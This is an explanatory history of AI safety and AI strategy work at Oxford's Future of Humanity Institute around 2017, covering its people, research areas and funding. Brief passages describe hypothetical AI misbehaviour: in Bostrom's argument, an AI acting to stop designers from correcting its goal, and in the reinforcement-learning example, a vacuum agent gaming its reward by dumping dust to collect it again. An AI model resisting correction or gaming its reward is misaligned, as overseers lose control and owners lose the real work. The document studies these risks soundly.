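# AI Safety and AI Strategy Research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute around 2017

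## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and what did it mean by AI safety and AI strategy?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. Its researchers studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but Bostrom also hired computer scientists, mathematicians and economists.

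FHI's first funding was meant to last three years. It came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist whose gift to Oxford was then the largest in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The gift also paid for a school of several institutes. Anders Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI's part was to look out for distant, overarching problems while the other institutes took narrower ones. Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

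### From human enhancement to superintelligence

FHI's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or devices that might improve memory and concentration. Its staff also wrote about global catastrophes and existential risk, but AI was not the main focus at first. FHI's web page *Macrostrategy Research Group* applies the term "existential risk" to events that threaten the survival of intelligent life from Earth or would permanently ruin its chances of a valuable future. This includes extinction and also catastrophes that the world survives but can never recover from.

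FHI turned to AI through a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon outgrew the rest. In January 2011, FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

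Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field. His case for worrying about one rests largely on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a trivial or harmful one. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that the same intermediate steps help achieve many different goals. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal, whether that is curing a disease or making paperclips, if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources. If both claims are true, a designer who gets the goal slightly wrong may face a system whose best plan includes stopping the designer from correcting it. The argument applies even if the machine has no malice or consciousness. Critics have attacked its assumptions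 that the system pursues a goal over time and that it is capable enough for its plans to succeed against human opposition.

The book became a bestseller. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly and that Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Many AI researchers were unpersuaded. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and an FHI research associate (an affiliate whose main post was elsewhere), replied in the same magazine with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) lists their reply under AI strategy.

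### Four research areas

By 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had published three tests for a research topic, which Sandberg reprints. The topic had to be critically important for humanity's future, others had to be neglecting it, and the researchers needed some idea of how to get an answer or at least a useful insight. In early 2017 FHI divided its work into four areas: macrostrategy, AI safety, AI strategy and biorisk (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017).

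Macrostrategy was the study of which "crucial considerations" shape what is at stake for humanity. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that drastically changes which course of action looks best. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" gives an example. If the aim is to bring about as much wellbeing as possible, and a civilisation spread across space could support vast numbers of good lives, then every year of delay in getting there loses some of that wellbeing. This seems to favour developing technology faster. But if such a civilisation would last a billion years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total, whereas cutting the chance of early extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it in expectation, or ten million times as much. On these premises, caution therefore matters more than speed. A reader who rejects the premises, for instance because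 future people should count for less or because ethics is not a matter of adding up wellbeing, need not accept the conclusion.

Biorisk, which FHI also called biosecurity, meant working with institutions around the world to reduce the danger from the worst pathogens. The lead biorisk researcher, Piers Millett, came from the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and in early 2017 he was briefing the World Health Organization on which pathogens to prioritize.

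The other two areas concerned AI. FHI defined AI safety as "researching computer science techniques for building safer artificially intelligent systems". AI strategy was the study of how "geopolitics, governance structures, and strategic trends" would affect the development of advanced AI. Suppose a program could run a drug company's research from start to finish, faster and better than the company's own scientists. An AI safety researcher would ask how to train it so that its operators can halt an experiment halfway, without the program learning to avoid being halted. An AI strategy researcher would ask whether any of three companies in two countries, each a few months from finishing such a program, would spend those months on testing, and what agreement or law would make that more likely. The safety researcher can work with mathematics and code, while the strategy researcher needs political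 science, economics and history, and can't run laboratory experiments.

The research of 2016 already followed this division. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a method for interrupting certain learning programs without altering what they learn. Bostrom finished a paper on whether AI developers should publish their research openly, since openness may also intensify competition between them. He also wrote with Dafoe and FHI's Carrick Flynn about what governments should aim for as machine superintelligence approaches. An earlier proposal for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, stated that the practical purpose of such work was to develop policies that governments, industry leaders and others could enact to reduce the long-term risks of AI and increase its benefits.

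FHI took up both subjects because neither looked sufficient alone. Sandberg recalls a growing conviction that a technical solution might not be enough, since somebody would still have to adopt it. If a safety method makes a system slower or more expensive, developers in a close race have a reason to skip it, so these drawbacks matter for strategy as well as for engineering. The two subjects overlapped in practice. At a May 2016 workshop run by FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, participants discussed geopolitics as well as technical methods of control (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, Sebastian Farquhar, who worked on policy at FHI, observes that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept up with the growth of AI safety research. From late 2017 FHI increasingly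 called the strategic side of its work "AI governance".

Few other groups were active. MIRI worked on the mathematical foundations of reasoning machines, and MIRI (2017) said its biggest news of 2016 was a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Russell had just opened a centre at Berkeley to study machines that learn what people want. DeepMind in London was building up a safety team, which Victoria Krakovna had recently joined when she spoke to the Future of Life Institute (2016), a charity she had co-founded. Researchers at OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, worked on practical safety problems in machine learning. These groups knew one another well. FHI and DeepMind researchers, for example, met weekly in 2016 and held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London.

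### Agents, rewards and policies

Much of FHI's technical work concerned reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A robot vacuum cleaner can serve to explain the vocabulary. The vacuum cleaner is the agent, meaning the thing that chooses. Its actions are the moves open to it: forward, turn, suck, return to the charging dock. The reward function is a rule, written by the designers, that turns what happens into a number, say one point for each gram of dust collected. The policy is the agent's own rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "if the battery is low, go to the dock". Reinforcement learning is the process that improves the policy so that it earns more reward. (This sense of "policy" has nothing to do with government.)

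In *Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto describes the process as a loop. At time step *t*, the agent receives a description of the current state, *s*<sub>t</sub>, and takes one of the actions available in that state, *a*<sub>t</sub>. One step later it receives a numerical reward, *r*<sub>t+1</sub>, and enters a new state, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to rely on the rewards, which may come long after the actions that led to them.

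For that reason the agent has to maximise a total over time and not just the next reward. The usual total is

*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's battery is low. If it carries on, it collects one point in each of the next three steps and then stops dead in the hall. If it goes to the dock, it collects nothing for two steps and then one point in each of the following ten. With γ at 0.9, carrying on is worth 2.71 and docking about 5.28, so the better policy is to dock. With γ at 0.5 the figures are 1.75 and about 0.5, and the better policy is to run the battery flat. The designers have changed one number, and with it the behaviour.

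The agent does not have these totals in advance. In one common method, it estimates the total reward that will follow each combination of state and action. After each step, it adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the best next move, and shifts the old estimate slightly towards that sum. Over thousands of steps, the estimates become accurate and the policy improves. The agent must sometimes try actions that look poor, or it might never find the dock, but this exploration might also lead it to fall down the stairs.

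The example also shows where safety problems come from. The designers wanted a clean floor, but their reward function counts dust collected. A vacuum cleaner that learned to empty its bin onto the carpet and suck the dust up again would earn more points than one that cleaned the room once and stopped. It would be useless to its owner even though nothing in it had malfunctioned. The designers can't rely on more powerful learning to fix this, because a better learner is more likely to find the trick.

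### Why the agents were small

The systems that worried Bostrom did not exist in 2017, and neither did the chatbots that later made AI familiar, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. But reinforcement learning had recently produced AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Reinforcement learning also fitted Bostrom's argument closely, because a reinforcement learning agent is built to pursue a specified quantity, its reward. Researchers could therefore study a machine with the wrong goal by giving an agent the wrong reward function and observing its behavior.

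Small simulations made it easier to observe how agents behave. In a "gridworld", a toy environment of perhaps a few dozen squares, a researcher can calculate the best possible policy exactly, compare it with the one the agent has learned, and trace any difference to its cause. The experiment costs almost nothing, and even a disastrous failure by the agent harms nobody. Mathematical models let researchers prove results that hold for every agent that satisfies the assumptions, however capable, so the results can in principle cover machines that nobody has built.

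Some of the mathematics was very abstract. In 2016, Jan Leike of FHI, with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, published a solution to the grain of truth problem in game theory. In this problem, several agents try to predict one another, and each agent's best policy depends on its predictions. It is hard to find a set of possible policies wide enough to include the ones the agents will actually adopt when they reason this way. Without such a set, each agent is choosing among hypotheses about its rivals that are all false. The result matters for the theory of interacting machines, but it was far from practical use.

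Sandberg says FHI members began publishing at AI conferences partly because many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Reviewers there could check theorems and experiments on standard problems. Ough says FHI researchers were among the first anywhere to do empirical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. That claim needs some care when applied to 2017, because two of his main examples are a training method that Leike helped create after leaving FHI and a test of truthfulness that came some years later.

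A toy model can mislead if real systems are built differently. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his early work on nanotechnology, raised this worry about safety research, which he thought focused too narrowly on the single agent with a goal. In early 2017 he was already circulating drafts of an alternative, which became *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that companies could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, and that engineers were more likely to build systems of that kind anyway. If Drexler was right, a theorem about reward-maximising agents still holds, but it applies to fewer of the machines that people will use. The theorem still matters wherever developers choose to build agents, and they may have commercial reasons to do so, because a system that can pursue a goal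 by itself saves its owner the work of directing every step.

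## Who worked on AI at the institute in 2017, and how was the effort divided?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) entered 2017 with about 24 people, including research associates and support staff, according to its annual review of 2016. It had grown by a third over the year, so it must have started 2016 with about 18. Several of the 24 did no work on AI. Piers Millett worked on biosecurity and Kathryn Mecrow handled administration, while the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves had come to set up a separate institute for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

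The review has no breakdown by subject, so the table combines descriptions of individual researchers' work from the review and from FHI's updates for the first three quarters of 2017. It leaves out administrators, outside co-authors such as Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organisation Ought, and people for whom AI was a minor interest that year, such as Anders Sandberg. "Unstated" means that FHI named the person without giving a position.

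| Name | Status in 2017 | Work on AI | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | Research fellow | Oracles, low-impact AI, value learning | Technical |
| Owain Evans | Research fellow | Human supervision of learning agents; survey of AI researchers | Technical, some strategy |
| Eric Drexler | Researcher | AI as separate services | Technical, some strategy |
| Jan Leike | Research associate, employed by DeepMind | Theory of general learning agents | Technical |
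| Girish Sastry | Intern | Preventing catastrophes during training | Technical |
| William Saunders | Intern | Preventing catastrophes during training | Technical |
| Neal Jean | Intern, from Stanford | Preventing catastrophes during training | Technical |
| Sebastian Schulze | Unstated | Choosing when to observe rewards | Technical |
| Ryan Carey | Unstated | New project with Evans | Technical |
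| Toby Ord | Researcher | Forecasting exercise; safety work with DeepMind | Both |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Researcher | Safety benchmarks; responses to sudden progress | Both |
| Clare Lyle | Intern | AI and security with Brundage; learning agents with Evans | Both |
| Nick Bostrom | Director | AI policy, advice to developers and officials | Strategy |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research fellow | Misuse, openness, enforceable agreements | Strategy |
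| Carrick Flynn | Research project manager | Building the strategy team; surveillance, international coordination | Strategy |
| Allan Dafoe | Research associate, on leave from Yale | Leading the strategy team; research agenda | Strategy |
| Ben Garfinkel | Unstated | International governance, historical cases | Strategy |
| Carl Shulman | Unstated | AI policy with Bostrom | Strategy |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Researcher, leaving in mid-2017 | AI and security, risk policy | Strategy |
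| Katja Grace | Research associate | Survey of AI researchers | Strategy |
| Jade Leung | Doctoral student at Oxford | Design of global governance | Strategy |
| Baobao Zhang | Doctoral student at Yale, visiting Oxford | Surveys of public opinion | Strategy |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Intern | Game theory of AI races | Strategy |

### The technical researchers and their interns

Armstrong, Evans and Drexler had technical projects throughout 2017, whereas most of the others on the technical side came for a few months. They did not work as a single team. Armstrong developed theory, partly with researchers at DeepMind. Drexler circulated drafts of his alternative to the single all-purpose agent and joined a project on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system err. Evans ran experiments. His doctorate was in philosophy, but one of his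 two supervisors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on machine learning, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020). He came to FHI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015 and became a research scientist in 2017.

FHI had hired a fourth technical researcher, Leike, in 2016, but he soon moved to DeepMind and remained at FHI only as an associate. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) still includes his research among the institute's AI safety results.

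Evans relied heavily on interns. He had expanded the internship programme in 2016, and that November a LessWrong user, crmflynn (2016), passed on a call for people to work on AI safety and reinforcement learning, in *FHI is accepting applications for internships in the area of AI Safety*. Sastry, Saunders and Jean had joined by mid-2017. They did engineering as well as research, and Evans lists Saunders and Sastry as the first two authors of the team's main paper that year, with himself last.

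The internship programme was open to people near the start of a research career. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised paid internships of about twelve weeks in Oxford, beginning in September 2018 or later. Applicants needed a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, but research experience was only "desirable". Past interns had, for example, written a software library for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. FHI also asked for permission to share applications with partner organisations, which might have places for applicants it could not take. It later required research experience and said that a successful applicant would typically be in graduate school. In 2020 it replaced the internship with a visiting fellowship.

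The number of interns overstates how much of the work they did. Three interns who each stay for twelve weeks work 36 weeks in total, less than one full-time researcher works in a year. Some stayed longer than the minimum, however. Sastry and Jean were still working with Evans in the third quarter, when he began a new project with both of them and with Carey and Stuhlmüller.

### The strategy researchers

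At the start of 2017, the people working on AI strategy were mainly Bostrom, Brundage and Flynn, with Dafoe as an associate in the United States. FHI had hired Brundage for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint venture with Cambridge that Bostrom directed. Flynn's post was in project management, but he also did research. In the second quarter he was studying how AI and encryption might be used to detect crimes while revealing little about innocent people.

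The group had changed considerably by the autumn. Dafoe had taken a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with FHI, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) credited him and Flynn with organising the strategy team. Over those three months he also wrote evidence for a House of Lords committee with Brundage, worked on an unpublished research agenda, and handled the team's relations with Oxford University. Leung had just joined as a doctoral student in international relations, and Besiroglu had arrived as an intern to model races between AI developers. Garfinkel was working on historical cases and international governance. He had graduated from Yale the year before in physics, mathematics and philosophy, according to the career guide *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*.

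Many of these people formally belonged to other institutions. Zhang, for example, was a doctoral student at Yale and an exchange scholar at Nuffield College, Oxford, in 2017–2018, and she says her affiliation with FHI's governance centre began in 2018. But FHI described her surveys alongside its employees' work in its update for the third quarter of 2017.

Flynn and Dafoe had also set up a much larger group, the Global Politics of AI Research Group, in 2016. By the end of that year it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. The table includes only people whose own work FHI described. Counting the whole group as FHI researchers would make the technical side look tiny, but GovAI, the organisation that eventually grew out of this work, describes the group as based at Yale, and FHI did not say how many hours the volunteers gave.

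### Counting the two sides

The table lists nine people on the technical side, eleven on the strategy side and three who did both. The total of 23 is close to FHI's 24 only by coincidence, because the table covers a whole year and includes interns and visiting students but no administrators or biosecurity specialists.

The gap between the two sides is smaller if only people FHI described as staff are counted. The technical staff were Armstrong, Evans and Drexler. The strategy staff were Bostrom, Brundage, Flynn and Farquhar, who left mid-year to do a doctorate. Ord and Cotton-Barratt worked on both. The strategy side had more people mainly because it attracted more students, associates and people of uncertain status, and much of its extra capacity depended on Dafoe's year of leave.

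FHI's own count of its technical researchers is consistent with this. In an advertisement for a technical post at the end of 2017, FHI said that three researchers worked on technical AI safety, besides Bostrom. It did not name the three, but Armstrong, Evans and Drexler are the obvious candidates. Its reason for mentioning Bostrom is less clear, since his work that year was on policy and macrostrategy. FHI noted in the advertisement that he wrote *Superintelligence*, so it may have included his name to attract applicants.

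Even these researchers did not work only on AI, so counting them does not measure how much effort it received. Armstrong spent part of 2017 on a paper with Sandberg about whether alien civilisations might be waiting for the universe to cool before using their computers. Drexler was also speaking about atomically precise manufacturing, his older subject. Ord worked on both strategy and safety, running a forecasting exercise on AI and working with DeepMind on safety, but by the third quarter he was giving most of his time to a book on existential risk. Bostrom also directed the institute. Payroll records or timesheets could show how much effort each subject received.

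The boundary between AI safety and AI strategy was also uncertain. In the first half of 2017, FHI grouped its researchers under headings, one of which covered both macrostrategy and AI strategy. In the first quarter it put seven people under that heading and three under AI safety, but the seven included Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who mostly wrote about biosecurity. Lyle appeared on the strategy side in one quarter, helping Brundage with a workshop report on AI and security, and in Evans's technical team in the next. FHI reported the survey of AI researchers' forecasts under AI strategy in the 2016 review and under AI safety in mid-2017, when it described Evans's part in the survey. GovAI (2018) later included the survey among its own publications.

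### The launch of the Governance of AI Program

In its annual review, which the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates to 25 January 2017, FHI called AI strategy an area where it had a "comparative advantage" and promised "an even stronger focus" on it in the coming year. It was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from an American university for this work, and it wanted more research on what to do if advanced AI arrived unexpectedly soon.

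FHI followed up on both plans. In the first quarter, Bostrom began a project on what AI safety researchers could do if little time remained. Cotton-Barratt then led a workshop on measures that people could adopt quickly if AI progressed much faster than most expected, and Brundage ran another on planning for uncertain AI futures. FHI never named the specialist it had in mind. Dafoe fits the description well, though he came on sabbatical and was still a research associate at FHI in the autumn.

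At the end of the year FHI announced the Governance of AI Program, which gave the strategy work its own organisation, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). Its stated aim was to steer AI "toward the common good". The programme would follow existing uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on more advanced systems that did not yet exist. FHI named no other staff. The most likely members were the people Dafoe and Flynn had already gathered, so the launch probably added less capacity than the announcement might suggest.

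The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) traces the programme to Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, founded in 2015. GovAI instead names a Yale group, which Dafoe and Flynn started in 2016, as a predecessor. Both accounts can be right, because the programme brought together Bostrom's centre and Dafoe's network.

The governance group grew quickly, and by the end of 2018 it had become the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with Dafoe as director. GovAI reported five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Leung and a new colleague, Markus Anderljung, managed projects, together filling the equivalent of one and a half full-time posts. A year earlier, FHI had counted only three researchers on technical safety, some of whom also worked on other subjects.

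### Did strategy grow at the expense of technical safety?

The quarterly updates suggest a shift towards strategy. Six people working on AI (Dafoe, Shulman, Garfinkel, Besiroglu, Zhang and Leung) had their own entries in the third quarter of 2017 but not in the second, and all six worked wholly or partly on strategy. These entries make the shift look faster than it was, because not all six were new to FHI. Dafoe had been an associate since at least 2016, and FHI described only Besiroglu and Leung as having just joined. Still, no new researcher joined Armstrong, Evans and Drexler in the technical core that year, and FHI had already lost most of Leike's time.

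FHI was still trying to expand its technical work. In mid-2017 it invited people with a machine-learning background to apply for safety internships, and it told donors that further money would probably go to machine learning and technical safety as well as to strategy. When it announced the governance programme, it had one internship open in AI policy and another in AI safety and reinforcement learning, and it said that posts in technical safety would follow.

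The most substantial of these offers was a full-time, two-year postdoctoral post, with applications closing on 10 January 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute wanted someone with a doctorate and a strong publication record in machine learning or a nearby field, who would publish at major conferences, raise money and perhaps hire others, so it was looking for someone who could build a second experimental group alongside Evans's. The same advertisement said that FHI was also recruiting another research scientist. Filling both posts at once would have increased the technical group from three people to five.

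Hiring took longer than that. In a second advertisement, which closed on 30 April 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered a two-year research fellowship in AI safety to people with a bachelor's or master's degree and some publishing experience. It promised mentoring to those new to the subject. FHI still gave the number of technical researchers as three. It may have copied the sentence from the earlier advertisement, or nobody may have started in the postdoctoral post yet.

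The balance moved towards strategy because strategy work expanded while the technical core stayed the same size, though FHI was looking for people to add to it. Nothing in the published updates suggests that FHI took a post away from technical safety to pay for governance work.

FHI explained the change only briefly, citing comparative advantage without saying what that advantage was. In the same review, it wrote that policymakers were taking more interest in AI and had consulted FHI several times, but it did not present this as the reason for the new emphasis. By mid-2017 it was also drawing attention to a shortage of people, noting that Farquhar's overview of funding had found slow growth in AI strategy work and that Brundage had written a career guide to bring more researchers into it.

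Other explanations are plausible but rest on inference. DeepMind and OpenAI were building technical safety teams, and a university institute could not easily match a company's salaries or computers. Leike's move fits that explanation, though one departure is weak evidence. FHI had fewer rivals in strategy research, where it also had Bostrom's reputation and access to parliamentary committees. An institute in that position would gain more from an extra political scientist, if it could find a good one, than from an extra programmer.

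According to Sandberg, FHI typically moved on from a subject once it had helped a field to form and the field could stand on its own. Its advertisements for two-year posts in technical safety suggest that it was not leaving that field to the companies in 2017. The AI work it did later hand on was governance, when GovAI became an independent non-profit organisation in 2021.

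## Who paid for the work, and how did outsiders judge it?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) spent £1.1m in 2016, according to a private donor who compared AI safety organisations that December. In spring 2017, FHI said it expected to spend about £1.3m over the year, and that its funds and pledged income should last until early 2020 if it hired three more people and did not grow further. At £1.3m a year, that implies it had about £3.6m in hand or pledged.

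None of these figures comes from audited accounts. The donor was writing before the end of 2016, so the £1.1m must include an estimate for the last few weeks. Income is harder to establish than spending. The *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports that FHI raised £1.4m in new pledges that year, but a pledge can cover several years. The total may also include an offer from a donor, Luke Ding, to pay William MacAskill's salary for five years, which had little to do with AI.

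### The March 2017 grant

Much of FHI's financial security came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker that mainly distributed the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes a grant of £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425, for general support rather than a particular project. FHI planned to put £1m into its unrestricted reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. FHI's quarterly update put the grant at roughly £1.7m, probably because it included a separate grant of £88,922 that FHI used to hire Piers Millett for its biosecurity work.

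The £1m increased FHI's reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327m. At FHI's planned rate of spending for 2017, the old reserves would have lasted three months and the new ones about a year.

Reserves mattered to FHI because most of its money came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly and in large amounts. If a researcher's grant ended in June and FHI had applied for another that would start in January, then without reserves FHI couldn't promise to pay the researcher for the six months in between. A good researcher might take another job before the decision came. FHI also couldn't offer anyone a job except on condition that it won the grant. With a year's costs in the bank, it could make a firm offer and look for the grant afterwards.

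FHI had already had to cover gaps in grant funding for its researchers. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier discussion of whether FHI needed donations, reports that FHI was paying Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg from its "non-assigned" money until it could find grants for them. Open Philanthropy thought £327,000 was too little to cover many such gaps.

### Grants for particular projects

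According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the school, FHI's original backer, stopped funding the institute in 2015. Three other funders announced large grants that year, each for a specific project.

The first grant came in July from the Future of Life Institute, for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre that FHI set up with Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended amount of $1.5m. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives £1m, the same sum converted and rounded. The grant was a large part of the programme's first round, which awarded nearly $7m. Musk had given the programme $10m, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, so Open Philanthropy was already supporting FHI indirectly. Neither university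 published its share of the $1.5m.

In August the European Research Council awarded Bostrom €2m, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The project looked for a better rule than the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to hold back from an activity until they know it is safe. Bostrom's team argued that this advice can be self-defeating, because the research needed to find out whether something is safe may also be dangerous, as when biologists make a virus more infectious to study it. Machine intelligence was only one of the project's examples. *Uncertainty and Precaution*, an entry in the European Union's CORDIS database of research projects, lists publications including Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and a paper on hazardous information in biotechnology. The grant was still running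 in early 2021. If FHI spent it evenly over five years, the usual length of such grants, it would have covered about a quarter of FHI's 2017 budget.

The third grant was the largest, but FHI received only part of it. In December the Leverhulme Trust gave £10m for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes the centre as a collaboration between Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Cambridge led and housed the centre, and Bostrom ran the Oxford branch. FHI did not say how much of the £10m went to Oxford.

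Armstrong and Owain Evans, two of FHI's three main technical researchers, held fellowships under the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. The University of Oxford's page *Owain Evans* later lists him as "Alexander Tamas Research Scientist". This job title suggests that Tamas, a technology investor, paid for the posts, but neither FHI nor Oxford stated an amount.

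### How much went to technical safety and how much to strategy?

FHI did not publish a breakdown of its budget by subject, and the grants allow only a partial one. The Tamas fellowships most clearly funded technical safety, but their size is unknown. The £1m for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre most clearly funded strategy, though Oxford announced that it would support technical research as well as policy. At least some of the Leverhulme money went to strategy, since GovAI thanked the trust as one of its funders in 2018. The European grant mostly funded macrostrategy and biorisk.

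FHI could spend the 2017 grant on either AI safety or AI strategy research. Open Philanthropy's page on the next large award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, states that the 2017 money helped pay for part of the Governance of AI Program but does not give the amount.

Dividing £1.3m equally among the 24 or so people at FHI gives a rough guess of £54,000 each, or £160,000 for the three main technical researchers and £220,000 for the four people who worked mainly on strategy. Both figures are probably too low, because some of the 24 were associates whose salaries came from elsewhere, which left FHI's money to be split among fewer people. The guess also leaves out interns and assumes that a professor and an administrator cost the same.

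The only exact figures for governance funding alone are from 2018, when GovAI reported $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and a $250,000 grant that it shared with the survey researcher Baobao Zhang.

### FHI's share of the field

Sebastian Farquhar, then at FHI, estimated spending across the whole field in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He counted strategy, ethics and outreach as AI safety, provided that the organisation was explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence.

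| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $6.56m |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m |

In 2014 FHI and MIRI accounted for almost all the field's spending. Two years later more than fifty organisations had some kind of programme. FHI's £1.1m for 2016 was worth about $1.4m, which was at most a fifth of the field's total. The true share was smaller because FHI also worked on other subjects. FHI was growing more slowly than the field, and the same calculation for 2017 gives a share of at most 15 per cent.

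Farquhar found that budgets for AI strategy rose by only about 20 per cent in 2016, while the field's total budget doubled. He called FHI, together with its joint centre with Cambridge, the only large strategy group. FHI was therefore a modest part of the whole field, though it dominated the small area of strategy research.

Farquhar stressed that these estimates are rough, and he called the forecast for 2017 "a very loose guess". For company laboratories, he asked some researchers how they divided their time and assumed that each full-time safety researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. By this method, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded post at a charity to OpenAI would count for roughly ten times as much spending, even if they did no more work. Some of the growth in his table reflects such moves. For organisations that worked only partly on AI, such as FHI, he estimated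 the relevant share from their lists of projects. He left out mainstream computer science that might make AI safer, so the table covers a community of people with a shared concern rather than all useful research.

In February 2017, a month before Open Philanthropy published its grant, he warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when academic grants that supported FHI and others would end. FHI estimated that it then had enough money to last more than a year past the cliff.

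### Open Philanthropy's case and its doubts

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. He was also impressed by the breadth of FHI's other researchers. Open Philanthropy valued FHI's joint work with DeepMind because DeepMind was a leading developer of AI. Open Philanthropy also knew of no other group with a record comparable to FHI's on strategic questions.

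Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about its reservations for a public explanation of a grant, and FHI's staff had reviewed the page before publication. It thought that junior researchers got little attention from a senior scientist, and that with more guidance they might choose better projects or carry them out better. It accepted that Bostrom had deliberately chosen to give them little supervision, and that this was not necessarily a bad choice. But it believed that Bostrom himself did a large part of FHI's most important work, which already had funding, so doubling FHI's budget might produce much less than double its results. It also considered FHI inexperienced in policy work and somewhat weak in machine learning and biotechnology, which could damage its credibility or lead it to miss important points.

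The concern about supervision applied to the grant because £620,452 of it was for junior staff. Evans's group partly addressed this concern, since he worked closely with his interns on shared experiments. The concern about machine learning is harder to assess from FHI's publications. Its best-known technical paper of 2016, on interrupting learning programs, had a co-author at DeepMind, so it is weak evidence of how much expertise FHI had in Oxford. Open Philanthropy expected new hires with a background in machine learning to help.

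### A donor's comparison with MIRI

The donor who reported the £1.1m instead read the papers each organisation produced in 2016 and compared them with its budget. MIRI had spent $1.75m and FHI roughly $1.4m. MIRI produced two of the five papers the donor listed as the year's most valuable, and shared credit for a third, whose lead author, Jan Leike, later joined FHI. The fourth was FHI's paper with DeepMind on interruption, and the fifth came from researchers at Google, OpenAI and American universities.

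FHI's research seemed more likely to be useful than MIRI's, because it addressed the problem more directly, and MIRI's mathematics might not apply to the kind of AI that people built. But if MIRI stopped its research, probably nobody else would do it, while other researchers might take up some of FHI's. The donor therefore decided to give to both institutes, with somewhat more to MIRI.

This was one person's judgement, and the donor admitted to not following some of the mathematics. The donor had interned at MIRI, had applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at several of the organisations. The method also disadvantaged FHI, because it compared its whole budget with its AI papers alone and gave no credit for conferences or advice to governments.

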